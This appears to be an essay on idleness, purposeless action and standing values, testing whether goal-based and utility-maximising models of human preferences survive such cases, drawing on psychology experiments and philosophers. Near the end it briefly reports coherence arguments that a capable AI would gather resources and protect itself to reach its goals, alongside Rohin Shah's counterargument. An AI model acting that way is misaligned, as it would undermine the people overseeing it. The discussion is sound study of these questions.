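A nurse coming off a night shift rests so that she can drive safely. Her rest has a purpose, so it can fail. If she gets up just as tired, she may try a nap next time. The first woman's half-hour couldn't fail in this way, because she wasn't trying to get anything out of it.

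A person at leisure can still have a pursuit. A birdwatcher sitting on his step, for example, is annoyed when a cat scares off the finches, and he waits for them to come back. Procrastination requires a task that the person means to do and keeps putting off. A student who scrapes moss instead of writing an essay due on Monday is procrastinating. She could also procrastinate by sitting still, but she would still be bothered by the essay.

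Boredom is a feeling that includes wanting something to do, and a person can be idle without it. A boy stuck at his grandmother's house for the afternoon with no task is both idle and bored, and he would jump up if anyone suggested a game. A woman idly watching a cat also has no task, but she might turn the game down.

The nurse, the birdwatcher and the student are easy cases for a goal-based model, and rest can even be the best choice for a maximiser. They differ from the idle woman mostly in what they would do if something changed, so someone watching over the fence could easily confuse them with her.

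Long stretches of idleness may be rare. Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014), in *Just think*, cite an American survey in which 95 per cent of adults had done at least one leisure activity in the past 24 hours, while 83 per cent had spent no time "relaxing or thinking". People who list what they did yesterday probably leave out short idle moments, such as two minutes at the window while the kettle boiled. Even so, the survey suggests that the argument from idleness has to rely on mind-wandering and on these short moments within busier hours to support its claim about how much of life has no goal.

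### O'Connor on idleness as freedom

Modern philosophers have mostly treated idleness as something to overcome. Brian O'Connor sets out their reasons and rejects them in *Idleness* (2018). Kant held that people need to make themselves into autonomous, integrated beings, and both he and Hegel thought people should be useful. Hegel also wanted them to accept the norms of their community, and Marx wanted them to contribute to the social good by working. Schopenhauer and Simone de Beauvoir warned that idle people get bored. If these philosophers are right, the woman on the step is neglecting her work or her character, and her idleness looks like a weakness.

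O'Connor sees idleness as a form of freedom, according to *Idleness*, Shippen's (2018) review of his book. He defines it as activity guided by no particular purpose, but he doesn't think it is mindless, because people who idle know what they are doing. Its main feature is freedom from the norms that make people effective members of modern society. An idle person does as they like without asking whether it is useful or improves them. O'Connor argues that in some respects such a person meets the usual criteria for freedom better than someone who is always working on themselves.

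He has a good case against the idea that idleness is a failure of will. A person's will fails when she resolves to do one thing and does another, as the student with the essay did. The woman on the step hasn't resolved to do anything that afternoon. A critic can still say she should have, but that is a complaint about her values.

Shippen objects that O'Connor mostly describes what idleness is free *from* and says little about who can afford it. She also thinks he underrates leisure by treating it as preparation for more work, when a tradition going back to Aristotle values leisure for its own sake. J. S. Russell (2022), in *Idleness as Play and Leisure*, agrees that people undervalue idleness but classes it as a form of play and leisure. That would blur the line between the woman and the birdwatcher, but it wouldn't settle whether the woman has a goal, since some play has one (skimming a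 stone until it bounces five times) and some doesn't.

O'Connor describes idle actions as spontaneous expressions of what people prefer to do, which helps defenders of goal-based models. The woman on the step pursues no goal, but she would rather sit in the sun than in the shade, and a model built on preferences can include that preference. His account also implies that people can't be idle in order to make a point. Someone who sits on her step all Sunday to defy an employer who expects her to answer emails is protesting, so she has a purpose and isn't idle.

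### People who need a pretext

In *Idleness aversion and the need for justifiable busyness*, Hsee, Yang and Wang (2010) argue that people dread idleness but need a reason to be busy. They gave 98 students a questionnaire, followed by a 15-minute wait. The students could hand in the questionnaire just outside the room and sit out the remaining time, or walk to another place, a round trip of 12 to 15 minutes. They got a chocolate either way. When both places offered the same chocolates, 32 per cent of the students chose the walk, compared with 59 per cent when one place had milk chocolate and the other dark, although an earlier test had found the two kinds equally appealing.

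The students who walked said afterwards that they had felt happier during the wait than those who sat. Cheerful people may have been more likely to walk, so in a second experiment Hsee, Yang and Wang told students where to go. Those they sent on the walk were also happier. People may enjoy walking more than sitting outside a room without their belongings, whatever they think of idleness in general.

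Hsee, Yang and Wang suggest that many of the goals people say they pursue may be little more than justifications for keeping busy. This would be awkward for goal-based models, because an observer who saw students walk 15 minutes for milk chocolate would conclude that they wanted milk chocolate, when they may have mainly wanted a reason to keep busy.

The chocolate experiment is weak evidence for this. Two chocolates can be equally popular in a group even if each student strongly prefers one of them. The experimenters varied which kind was further away, so if every student had followed her own taste, about half would have walked. With roughly 49 students in each group, 59 per cent isn't reliably more than half. Jarrett (2010), in *We're happier when busy but our instinct is for idleness*, describes a version with a bracelet that avoids this problem. Students could spend a 15-minute wait taking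 a bracelet apart and putting it back together. Most sat idle if they could only restore the original design, but they tended to do the work if they could make a second design that was just as attractive and useful. They may have needed an excuse to work, or found making something new more interesting.

The students who stayed put don't seem to have misjudged what they would enjoy. Chicago Booth Review's *Idle Trap* (2013) reports that when Hsee, Yang and Wang described the choice to other people, most predicted that walking would make a person happier. People seem willing to pass up a more pleasant fifteen minutes if they can't give a reason for it.

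### Alone with their thoughts

The experiments by Wilson and colleagues became well known because some participants chose to give themselves electric shocks. Students sat alone in a bare room for 6 to 15 minutes without phones or pens. In most of the studies, the researchers told them to entertain themselves with their thoughts, stay in the chair and stay awake. In the first six studies, 146 students rated their enjoyment at an average of 5.12 on a nine-point scale. In a small comparison at home, 15 people who only thought gave an average rating of 3.20, and 15 who could read, listen to music or use the web gave 6.87.

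The shock study's analysis covered only the 42 students who, after feeling the shock, said they would pay to avoid feeling it again. During 15 minutes alone with a shock button, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once, and one man did so 190 times. Wilson and colleagues concluded that most people would rather do something than nothing, even something unpleasant.

Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) reanalysed the original data in *Is thinking really aversive?* and disagreed. The middle of the enjoyment scale was labelled "somewhat enjoyable", so the average student had quite liked the experience. Of the 42 students, 57 per cent never pressed the button, and only 17 per cent gave themselves more than two shocks. When the experimenters asked the 18 who had pressed it why, 14 mentioned curiosity about the shock and four mentioned boredom. Twelve of the 18 had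 been thinking about pleasant things such as friends and beach holidays.

In their reply, *Would you fund this movie?*, Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) point out that the students already knew what the shock felt like. They also warn that people often invent explanations for their behaviour afterwards. Both points are reasonable, but later experiments favour curiosity as the explanation. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022) reasoned that people who only wanted a distraction would choose the mildest one available. They gave 70 people buttons for mild, medium, strong and random shocks. Sixty-two of them shocked themselves, and most tried every kind. In another study, one button produced no shock, yet 30 of 34 people still shocked themselves, although they chose mild shocks most often. People pressed the buttons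 most in the first few minutes, which fits curiosity. If they had been trying to escape their thoughts, they would probably have pressed more as time went on.

One of Eder and colleagues' results is less convincing than they suggest. When they let people satisfy their curiosity by sampling every shock beforehand, 79.7 per cent later shocked themselves, down from 88.6 per cent. They report the drop as statistically significant, but their test appears to treat the 88.6 per cent as exact, although it came from only 70 people. The drop is no longer significant if the comparison allows for chance in both groups.

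Wilson and colleagues add that their critics misunderstood what they were studying. The researchers had told nearly all their participants to think in enjoyable ways, so they were testing deliberate thought and not daydreaming. This answers one criticism but makes the experiments much less relevant to idleness, because a student who is trying to entertain herself on request has a task. More than half of the students in the first six studies said it was hard to concentrate, which implies that they had something to concentrate on.

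### Predicting and experiencing a wait

Hatano, Ogulmus and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking about thinking*, came closer to studying idleness. Across six experiments, they asked 259 students to sit and wait, usually for 20 minutes. The students could think about anything, but couldn't sleep, walk about, eat, or look at a phone or a watch. In most of the experiments, the students predicted how they would find the wait, and afterwards they rated it. The score, from 1 to 7, combined enjoyment, interest, engagement and lack of boredom.

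| Students | How they waited | Predicted | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 in Japan | In a quiet room | 2.67 | 3.34 |
| 30 in Japan | In a dark booth with soundproof headphones | 2.80 | 3.73 |
| 40 in Britain | In a room | 3.38 | 4.66 |
| 30 in Japan | In a room | 2.89 | 3.75 |
| 30 in Japan | In a room with internet news | 4.03 | 4.01 |

Students who only waited consistently found it better than they had expected. Making the prediction didn't cause this, because another 33 students who made none gave an average rating of 3.71. When an alarm interrupted the British students partway through, their average rating was 4.35, compared with a prediction of 3.52, so the difference wasn't just relief that the wait was over.

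The last two rows of the table come from an experiment in which students first chose between two lotteries, one that would probably let them read the news and one that would probably leave them with nothing to do. Most (87 per cent) chose the news lottery. The experimenters had decided the outcome in advance, and the students who got the news rated their 20 minutes only slightly higher than those who didn't. The difference was not statistically significant, though with 30 people in each group the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Hatano and colleagues don't claim that waiting is fun, and the ratings are around the middle of the scale, as in the earlier studies.

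None of these experiments shows whether people want to be idle. The participants were idle because a researcher had asked them to be, for a fixed time and with their phones in another room, whereas the woman on the step can get up whenever she likes. Students who chose the news may have been avoiding boredom they wouldn't have felt, so their choice is better evidence of what they expected than of how they value an idle half-hour.

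The 68 per cent who stayed put when a walk would have been pointless did choose idleness, in a sense, but that doesn't show they wanted it. They had no reason to go anywhere, and without one people stay where they are. A goal-based model doesn't need to include a goal of being idle here, because the lack of any desire to go elsewhere would explain their behaviour just as well.

### When the activity is its own goal

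A defender of goal-based models can answer any case of purposeless action by saying that the person did it for its own sake. The woman scraped moss because she wanted to scrape moss. This explanation is sometimes true and informative. A person who has an activity as a goal will usually take some trouble to do it, go back to it after an interruption, and mind if she can't. If the only evidence for the goal is that she did the thing, then citing the goal only redescribes what she did.

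An action doesn't necessarily have a goal just because one comes easily to mind. Carruthers (2025), in *Illusions of Intentionality*, argues that philosophers who concentrate on actions done for reasons leave out large parts of human behaviour, including habits, very fast or skilled actions, and actions driven directly by emotion. People overlook this because they readily explain such actions, even their own, in terms of beliefs and desires, which Carruthers calls illusory explanations. This view is striking because Carruthers also thinks there is a small goal behind each turn of a wandering mind.

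In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe connected intentional action with the question "Why?" in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. If someone asked why she is doing something replies that she didn't know she was doing it, she rejects the question. If she replies "for no particular reason", she accepts and answers it, just as someone who says "none" has answered a question about how much money she has in her pocket. A woman who pulls a leaf off a hedge as she walks past may therefore do it intentionally and for no reason.

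A defender of goal-based models can say that her goal was to get the leaf. That is right for a second or so, since she might well have tried again if her fingers had slipped. But this goal explains only how her hand moved, not why she bothered, and saying that she wanted a leaf just restates what needs explaining.

Anscombe also saw that "no particular reason" isn't always a believable answer. She imagines someone who finds all the green books in his house and spreads them out carefully on the roof. If he said he had no particular reason, we wouldn't understand him. His project takes many steps, each chosen to serve the next, and it would be very surprising if he had no purpose. This limits the problem purposeless action poses for goal-based models. Such action tends to be brief and easy, and the longer and more organised an activity is, the safer it is to assume that it has a goal.

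### Movements that nobody intends

People also do things they don't intend at all. The philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy, in *The Will* (1980), describes noticing that his tongue has been moving about in his mouth. He hadn't been aware of the movement and hadn't intended it under any description, but it wasn't a twitch or a spasm. He called such movements sub-intentional acts. Tapping a foot to music without noticing is another example.

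Saying that O'Shaughnessy's goal was to move his tongue would only rename the behaviour. He represented no outcome, made no effort to bring one about, and wouldn't have resumed the movement if he had stopped to swallow. A defender of goal-based models would do better to deny that the movement was something he did, and to class it with bodily processes such as digestion.

Helen Steward, in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), argues that such movements are the agent's own doing if the agent settles what happens, which requires the power to refrain. A man can stop jiggling his foot as soon as he notices it, but he can't stop digesting. In *Agential Settling Requires a Conscious Intention* (2015), Cohen explains that on Steward's view, a sub-intentional act can count as the agent's settling something if it is subordinate to her conscious systems, even though she has no conscious intention to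 perform it. Cohen disagrees and thinks settling does require a conscious intention.

Steward's view seems closer to how people treat one another. If a man's foot is shaking the table, his colleague will ask him to stop, and she'd be surprised to hear that it had nothing to do with him. Even if Cohen is right, a goal-based model could leave foot-jiggling out of its account of action but still wouldn't explain why the foot moves. The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie argues more generally that theories that start from intentional action have trouble giving a positive account of simpler kinds of agency.

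Irving takes the idea of guidance from Harry Frankfurt, whose *The Problem of Action* (1978) compares a spider that is walking with one whose legs move because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. The legs may move identically, but only the first spider guides them. Being ready to correct a movement is enough for guidance, so a driver who lets her car coast downhill is still guiding it. For Frankfurt, an agent acts when it guides its movements in this way, which a spider can do without having reasons.

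Frankfurt's account lets us describe an aimless stroll quite exactly. The woman gets up from her step and wanders round the garden. She is guiding her feet, because she catches her balance on a loose stone. But when a wheelbarrow blocks the way, she turns left and doesn't try to return to her earlier course, so she isn't guiding her route. Her attention may be unguided in the same way. A goal-based model can explain how she puts one foot in front of the other, but there is no goal that would explain her route. The claim that the stroll itself is her goal could still be informative. If the telephone rang and she came back out afterwards to carry on walking, that would be some evidence for it.

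### Actions out of emotion

Idle actions are usually calm, but people also act for no purpose when they are far from calm. In *Arational Actions* (1991), the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse gives the example of Jane, who hates Joan so much that she tears at a photograph of her and gouges out the eyes. Other people jump for joy, ruffle the hair of someone they love or kick a door that won't shut. Hursthouse calls an action arational if it meets three conditions:

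1. The person does it intentionally.
2. She doesn't do it for a reason, in the sense that nobody could truthfully complete the sentence "she did it in order to...".
3. She wouldn't have done it without the emotion.

Jane doesn't believe that damaging the picture will hurt Joan. If she did, her action would have an ordinary, if superstitious, goal. Defenders of the belief-desire model reply that she wants to scratch out the eyes in the picture and believes that her action is a way to do it. *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* (2015) responds that such pairs of beliefs and desires are neither necessary nor sufficient to cause emotional actions. Like Hursthouse, it treats emotion as a separate explanation for intentional actions.

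*The Problem of Expressive Action* sets out two related difficulties with explaining Jane's action by a purpose. The explanation may be wrong, because hatred moved her. And if hatred is enough to explain what she did, a purpose is redundant. This second difficulty is another form of the worry about renaming.

A goal guides Jane's movements, since she aims at the eyes and not at the corner of the picture, and tries again if her nail slips. But this doesn't explain why she has that goal. One could suggest that she aims to express her hatred. If so, she should be nearly as satisfied with another way of expressing it, such as writing a furious letter, and should choose between them by how well they express what she feels. Some people do behave like this, perhaps most clearly mourners at funerals, who think hard about which gesture would be fitting, but a man who kicks a door hasn't compared it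 with other ways of expressing what he feels.

### Activities with no end point

The defender's answer works best for activities that people value without wanting to finish them. Aristotle distinguished processes that aim at an end beyond themselves from activities that are complete at every moment. Someone building a house has not yet built it, and the building is over once he has, whereas someone looking at a view has already seen it and can go on looking. The philosopher Kieran Setiya makes a similar distinction in *Midlife* (2017) between telic activities, such as walking home, which aim at a final state, and atelic ones, such as going for a walk, which don't. Setiya thinks people who care only about telic activities are in a difficult position, because each success removes something that gave their lives a point.

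Suppose a man goes for a walk every evening. He buys good boots, refuses invitations that would keep him in, and takes a longer route home if he would otherwise get back too soon. Saying that he walks for the sake of walking explains all of this and predicts that he will be unhappy in a week of storms. It also rules out other explanations. If he were walking to lose weight, he could use a rowing machine instead, and if he wanted to get home, he would take the short way.

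Goal-based models can accommodate a man out for a walk with no destination if they allow an outcome to be something ongoing. He represents himself as out walking and corrects departures from that. Such a model can't treat his goal as a destination and measure his progress towards it. An observer who expected every goal to have an end point would mistake the walk for a laborious way of getting back to where he started.

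The evening walker isn't idle, though, because he has a pursuit, as the birdwatcher does. Someone who treats idleness itself as a pursuit is a harder case. The woman on the step may keep her Sunday afternoons free, turn off her phone and be cross if a visitor arrives. Then being idle is something she wants, and a goal-based model can explain why she keeps the afternoon free and predict that she will do the same next week. But once she is outside, that goal doesn't favour watching the cat over scraping the moss. If she tried to choose between them by asking which was the better way to be idle, she would be giving herself a task and would no longer be idle.

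## Momentary wants and standing values

The most direct reply to the argument from idleness is that a person can have a value without acting on it at the moment. The woman on the step may pursue nothing for half an hour, but she still cares about her children. On this view, idle people pursue no goal, but that tells us little about what they value.

### Active desires and standing ones

The reply depends on the distinction philosophers draw between occurrent and standing desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), an occurrent desire is playing some role in a person's mind at the moment, while a standing (or dispositional) desire is one she has even though it is playing none. Someone longing for a cup of tea has an occurrent desire. Ben, who wants new skates for two or three months before he gets them, has a standing desire that he feels only occasionally.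 A person can have an occurrent desire without acting on it, as when someone making breakfast is still thinking longingly of bed.

A want is therefore an occurrent desire, and a standing value is a standing desire that lasts. Ben's wish for skates is a borderline case because it will end when he buys them.

Some philosophers think that only occurrent desires are real, and that a so-called standing desire is just a disposition to produce them. If they are right, the woman on the step may have no desires at the moment. In reply, the encyclopedia gives the example of Nora, who notices a new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen. She notices it because she already wanted to know what tea was available, although she wasn't thinking about tea when she walked in. Philosophers who keep the word "desire" for active states can agree that something lasting in Nora explains this, and refuse only to call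 it a desire. Whatever we call this lasting state, people keep it while they are idle.

### Three people who want nothing

Suppose a woman is sleeping without dreaming. She has no thoughts or present wants, but it would be odd to say that she doesn't value her son's safety. It is more natural to say that she keeps her values and that sleep prevents her from acting on them, just as a glass packed in straw is still fragile although the straw prevents it from breaking. If values existed only while active, she would lose all of hers every night, and it would be a remarkable coincidence that the same ones came back every morning.

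Sleep is an easy case because a sleeper can't act, but an idle person can. Suppose the woman is awake on her step, scraping moss, when her son cries out and she jumps up at once. She would also have got up if she had smelled smoke, if a neighbour had shouted the boy's name, or if he had been quiet for too long. These events have little in common except that they bear on his safety. A single standing value explains all of these responses, whereas a new desire created by the cry would explain only one. The standing value also explains why she ignored a car alarm two streets away. Given that value, we would also expect her to sit down again if the cry turned out to have come from a television.

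Turchin writes that he himself could sit on a chair and not want anything, but still have values, such as his personal safety or the well-being of African animals. The second value is harder to detect than the mother's, because nothing near the chair is likely to bring it out. An observer would have to ask him about it or look at what he does on other days. Turchin's line about idleness leaves open whether idle people have values, but this example makes clear that he thinks they do and just don't show them.

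### Which models the reply defends

Turchin thinks wants may be a better basis for AI safety than values. He says wants are simpler to learn. For example, he can tell from his cat's meows whether she wants food, an open door or a cuddle, but he would have to make many assumptions to work out her values. He also says people know what they want but may have values they don't know about.

However, idleness causes the most trouble for models built on present wants. For a week, adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, carried pocket computers that prompted them seven times a day to report their desires. They reported a current desire in only half of their responses, and in 28 per cent they reported none in the past half-hour either. They may have overlooked faint desires, such as a preference for staying in the sun, but a model that describes people only by their active wants would still often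 have nothing to describe. When the boy cried, such a model would have to add a want with no apparent source.

A model built on standing values doesn't have this problem, because the mother values her son's safety all afternoon. But it doesn't explain what she does that afternoon, since her concern for her son is compatible with scraping moss, watching the cat or humming. It mainly predicts how she would respond to events that usually don't happen. The reply therefore shows that a description of a person's values can be correct while the person is idle, but not that those values account for most of what the person thinks and does, which a goal-based model must show to answer the argument from idleness. It also gives little support to the claim that the mind is always computing with goals, because a standing value may do nothing until something activates it.

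### When a disposition is only a tendency

The reply would be too easy if any disposition counted as a value. People are disposed to sneeze at pepper and to jiggle their feet in meetings, but they don't value doing either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the same problem for the simplest theory of desire, on which desiring something is being disposed to act to bring it about. A woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter, so the theory implies that she desires to stutter.

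The usual repair is that a person desires something if she is disposed to do *whatever she believes* is likely to bring it about. The woman with the stutter wouldn't take a drug that made it worse, but the mother would run, telephone or break a window, depending on what she thought would help her son. The philosopher Dennis Stampe objects that a nervous tennis player may serve in a certain way because he believes it will make him double-fault, even though he doesn't want to double-fault. One could answer that he isn't disposed to do *whatever* would produce a double fault, since he wouldn't deliberately hit the ball into the net.

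This repair deals with sneezes and stutters, but temptations are harder to handle. A dieter who can't keep away from the biscuit tin may be resourceful about getting it open.

### Scott Alexander's buttons

In 2011 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander suggested tests for telling a genuine preference from an urge. He imagined being on a diet with a cookie in front of him, and compared his temptation to eat it with a boy called Timmy's ambition to become an astronaut. The first two rows of the table show his conclusions, and the third shows how his tests apply to the woman on the step.

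| Desire | Would the person press a button to get the thing? | Would they press a button to remove the desire? | Would they later resent having been distracted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dieter's urge to eat a cookie | No | Yes | No |
| Timmy's ambition to be an astronaut | Yes | No | Yes |
| An idle urge to scrape moss off a brick | No | Probably wouldn't bother | No |

In the dieter's case, the first button would send a cookie from the shop straight to his stomach when none was in front of him. Alexander says he would have no urge to press it. He concludes that no part of him is trying to bring about a world in which he eats cookies, and that his urge is just a response to the cookie on the table. Timmy's ambition is different because it persists when his circumstances change.

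The woman wasn't trying to get a clean brick, so a button that cleaned it would be no use to her. But her urge isn't quite like the dieter's, since it doesn't conflict with anything she cares about and she has no reason to get rid of it. Her concern for her son passes all three tests. She would press a button to keep him safe, refuse one that stopped her caring, and be furious with anyone who had distracted her while he was in trouble. The reply needs a way to count her concern for her son as a value without counting the moss, and the tests provide one.

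They work less well in other cases. The first button suits people who want a result. Walking matters a great deal to the man who walks every evening, but he wouldn't press a button that put him back at his front door with the walk already done. A fair test of his desire would be a button that cleared his evening so that he could go out.

The second button raises a problem that philosophers have studied separately. Derek Parfit pointed out that some desires are implicitly conditional on their own continuation. Someone may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if she still feels like it then. Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, argues that such a desire is satisfied, in one ordinary sense, when it ends in the normal way, as hunger ends through eating. A pill that erased hunger would end the desire without satisfying it. Wittgenstein made a similar point against Bertrand Russell,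 who seemed to assume that a desire is for whatever ends it. On that view, if a man wanted an apple and a punch in the stomach took away his appetite, the punch would be what he had wanted.

Pressing the second button therefore doesn't show that a person never really wanted the thing. A hungry traveller with no food might press it gladly. Some lasting preferences also fail the test. Nora might have preferred tea to coffee for forty years and not mind if she woke up tomorrow with the opposite taste. Her preference is still a standing value, but the button picks out only the standing values that a person wants to keep.

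One of Alexander's readers objected to resentment as a test because a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible wouldn't be angry if a supernova destroyed some of its factories. Anger may be a way for people to signal their conscious goals to one another. A better sign might be whether the person tries to make up for lost time. Another reader noted that the same desire can pass the test at one time and fail it at another. Browsing a favourite website is an unwelcome temptation the night before a job interview but a pleasant way to unwind the night after.

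Alexander doesn't claim that the goals people endorse control their lives. He mentions someone who believes helping others matters most but gives away much less than half of their income. That person might pass all three tests, but an observer who used the result to predict their spending would usually be wrong.

### Desires that change with circumstances

The reply also assumes that a person has a settled set of values underneath their changing wants. A reader of Turchin's essay went further and argued that there must be a single ultimate value, because weighing two values against each other requires measuring both on a common scale.

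Kaj Sotala answered by describing a mind that never weighs its desires at all. It follows four rules:

1. In a normal state, it desires games.
2. When its blood sugar is low, it desires food.
3. In danger, it desires to run away.
4. In danger and with low blood sugar, it desires to freeze.

As circumstances change, one desire replaces another. Sotala allows that the rules have an evolutionary logic, since they helped survival on average, but the mind isn't trying to survive or to maximise anything else the desires have in common. This is especially clear with the fourth rule, where the mind does something that serves neither the desire for food nor the desire to escape. If it were weighing the two, we would expect it to choose one or find a compromise.

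Sotala's mind still has standing desires of a sort. Even while running away, it remains disposed to want games once it is safe. But it has no ranking of games against food that holds in every state, so the results of a button test would depend on when someone ran it. One could also add a fifth rule, that the mind desires nothing in particular when it is fed, safe and rested. Idleness would then be another state, and there would be no reason to think that the mind's busy states revealed what it really wanted while idle.

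This describes hunger and fear well. It seems less accurate for someone who spends a month deciding whether to take a job abroad, because she keeps both her career and her family in mind and compares them. Sotala would say that even here the outcome need not depend on a higher value. He compares the mind to a government, whose decisions depend heavily on parliamentary procedure, tradition and the voting system.

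### Wants at different levels of detail

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, doubts that there is a single correct account of what anyone wants. He starts with a thermostat that turns on the furnace when the temperature falls below a set point. An observer would naturally say that the thermostat wants the house to be warm. But if someone blocks the upstairs vents, the thermostat does nothing about it, and now it seems to want only the downstairs to be warm. The observer can keep revising the description to cover more situations, until it says only that the thermostat "wants" to send a signal when one voltage is lower than another. At that point the observer might as well use physics instead of talking about wants.

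Steiner thinks the best way to describe a person depends on the circumstances, and he uses himself as an example. In the environment where humans evolved, an observer could say that he wanted fresh fruit and vegetables. If he is given crisps, he seems to want whatever tastes good. If someone pumped heroin into his brain, he would want more heroin, and the observer would do better to describe his anatomy and chemistry. Each description works within certain limits, and none is the one true account of his values. Steiner accepts that people want things in the ordinary sense that it is useful to describe them this way, but he denies that the facts about a person's body and brain make any one description the right one.

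One of his readers replied that talk of wanting allows predictions that a more detailed model can't easily make. Someone who knows that Garry Kasparov wants to win can predict that he will beat a randomly chosen opponent, without being able to predict a single move. Similarly, we can be confident that the mother will get to her son without knowing which way round the table she will run.

Some descriptions of her are plainly worse than others. If she only wanted not to hear her son cry, she would welcome a button that soundproofed the garden, and she obviously wouldn't. Unusual situations can therefore rule out a description as well as reveal its limits. Steiner's point still holds for the descriptions that remain. Whether she wants her son to be safe, to be happy or to live as he chooses may not matter while he is six, but it may matter a great deal when he is twenty and takes up climbing.

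### Wanting nothing, and wanting to want nothing

The hardest cases for the reply are people who say they want nothing and would like to be that way. Turchin suggests that some meditators have a meta-value (a value about values) of having no values. Their reports need careful reading, because being free of wants for a few minutes is different from having no values.

*Content-Free Awareness* describes an experienced meditator who meditated for half an hour in a brain scanner. On a ten-point scale, he rated his mental content at 8 beforehand and 2 during the meditation. He said that in the last few minutes he was aware of nothing, not even the scanner's noise, and had no experience of self, time or space. He was sure he had been awake, and his EEG showed no signs of sleep. If his report is accurate, he had no conscious wants in those minutes, but the report is one man's memory of a period in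 which he says there was nothing to notice.

Gamma and Metzinger (2021), in *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, analysed answers from 1,403 people, most of them regular meditators, about a single experience of "pure awareness", meaning awareness of being aware. One of the 92 questions was "Did you have any desires?" People who reported little sense of time or effort also tended to report little desire. The link was modest for desire, and participants were choosing an especially clear experience from memory. When asked nearly the same question about "radiance" twice, about half of them also gave answers more than 10 points apart on a 100-point scale.

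These states usually end. *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators*, a review of research on experienced practitioners, finds that meditation reliably produces states of effortless awareness, but without significant differences between groups, which suggests a temporary state rather than a lasting trait. This is tentative because few of the studies had control groups. If it is right, most meditators, like the dreamless sleeper, stop wanting for a while but keep their values.

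Some people do lose their desires for longer, and they don't always like it. *The varieties of contemplative experience*, a study of difficulties Western Buddhists had with meditation, reports that some lost the desire for activities they used to enjoy, or the motivation to pursue goals, and described these changes as impairing. Others found that meditation became effortless after once taking great effort, and they generally welcomed that.

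An early Buddhist discourse, *To Uṇṇābha the Brahman*, addresses whether it is coherent to want not to want. Ānanda, a disciple of the Buddha, tells Uṇṇābha that the aim of the holy life is to abandon desire, and that the path to it includes concentration founded on desire. Uṇṇābha objects that such a path could never end, because nobody can abandon desire by means of desire. Ānanda asks whether Uṇṇābha had a desire to come to the monastery and whether it subsided when he arrived, and Uṇṇābha says it did. In the same way, Ānanda says, a person who becomes fully liberated no longer has the desire for liberation.

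This is a good answer to Uṇṇābha. A desire to be without desires can't be fulfilled while it is active, but neither can a desire to be asleep, and people fall asleep every night. The harder question is whether someone who has become free of desires still *values* not wanting. She can do so without contradiction if she values only the absence of active wants, because a standing value needn't be active. If she also valued having no standing values, that would itself be a standing value, so she could get what she valued only by ceasing to value it.

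Alexander's second button can give a strange result for a monk who has spent thirty years trying to abandon desire. He might well press it to remove all of his desires, including that one, and the test would then treat his life's ambition like a craving for a cookie. But he might refuse if he wanted the insight that frees Ānanda's liberated person. The button would remove his desires without giving him that insight, just as Wittgenstein's punch takes away a man's appetite without giving him the apple he wanted.

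A different button that gave people their desires back would be more useful. The meditators who found their loss of motivation impairing would presumably press it. Someone who had no desires and would decline to press it still has a standing value, which a model built on standing values could include. Someone with no inclination either way would have no such value, and it would be hard to say that she endorsed her condition.

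## Whether idleness can count against utility maximisation

Even the behaviour of someone with no wants and no standing values fits some utility function, so idleness can't refute the claim that people act as if they maximise utility. It could count against a more specific account of what a person maximises, but less often than one might expect, because a sensible maximiser often stops working.

### A utility function for any afternoon

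Take everything that happens during the woman's half-hour on her step, in order. She watches the cat, scrapes the moss and goes in when it gets cold. Call this sequence h\*, and define a utility function over all the histories that could have happened instead:

U(h) = 1 if h = h\*, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

Her half-hour scored 1 on U, and no other could have scored more, so she maximised U. If she had written a poem or lain face down on the lawn instead, she would have maximised another function of the same kind.

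Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) gives a version of the utility function that also covers what an agent would have done in other circumstances. It assigns 1 to an action if the agent would take it after the history so far, and 0 if not. If the woman would have gone indoors had the telephone rung, going indoors after it rings scores 1.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms seem to demand more than this, since people's choices can violate them. Shah, an AI safety researcher, explains that most of the axioms concern gambles, and an observer who watches a single history sees no gambles. Only transitivity still applies, which requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The observer can always satisfy this requirement by ranking what happened above everything that didn't.

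The axioms rule out more behaviour if an outcome is a snapshot of the world at one moment, but snapshots leave out much of what people care about. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home ends up where she started with less money, yet she may have had the weekend she wanted. A man who takes a walk every evening also ends up where he started, and he may have wanted the walk itself. To include trips and walks, a defender of the model has to count histories as outcomes, but if any history can count, the model fits any behaviour.

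### Shah's twitching robot

Shah was writing about AI risk. Other writers had argued, in what are known as coherence arguments, that a very intelligent machine would maximise expected utility, because an agent that doesn't will accept avoidable losses. Katja Grace (2021) illustrates such a loss in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* with an imaginary assistant. It buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for something no better than what it had for $5. Some writers went on to conclude that a machine clever enough to avoid such losses would pursue goals, and would gather resources and protect itself to reach them.

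Shah argues that an agent can be represented as a utility maximiser without being goal-directed. He imagines a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated list of actions. None of them aims at anything, but each perfectly maximises its own trivial utility function. Nobody can exploit them either, since they don't seem to have preferences that a trader could use against them. Shah adds that such an agent could even be intelligent, in the sense that it predicts the world accurately, if its predictions don't affect what it does.

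He agrees that nobody would build one. His claim is only about what follows from the mathematics, and it is correct. A defender therefore can't show that the woman had a goal by producing a utility function that fits her half-hour, and a critic can't use her lack of a goal to show that no utility function fits it.

Twitching is not the goal of the robot in the example. A robot whose goal was to twitch as much as possible would look after its battery and oil its joints, and Shah agrees that a powerful machine of that kind would be dangerous. There is a similar difference between a woman who happens to be idle and one who keeps her Sundays free and turns off her phone to stay idle.

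### When a utility model is worth using

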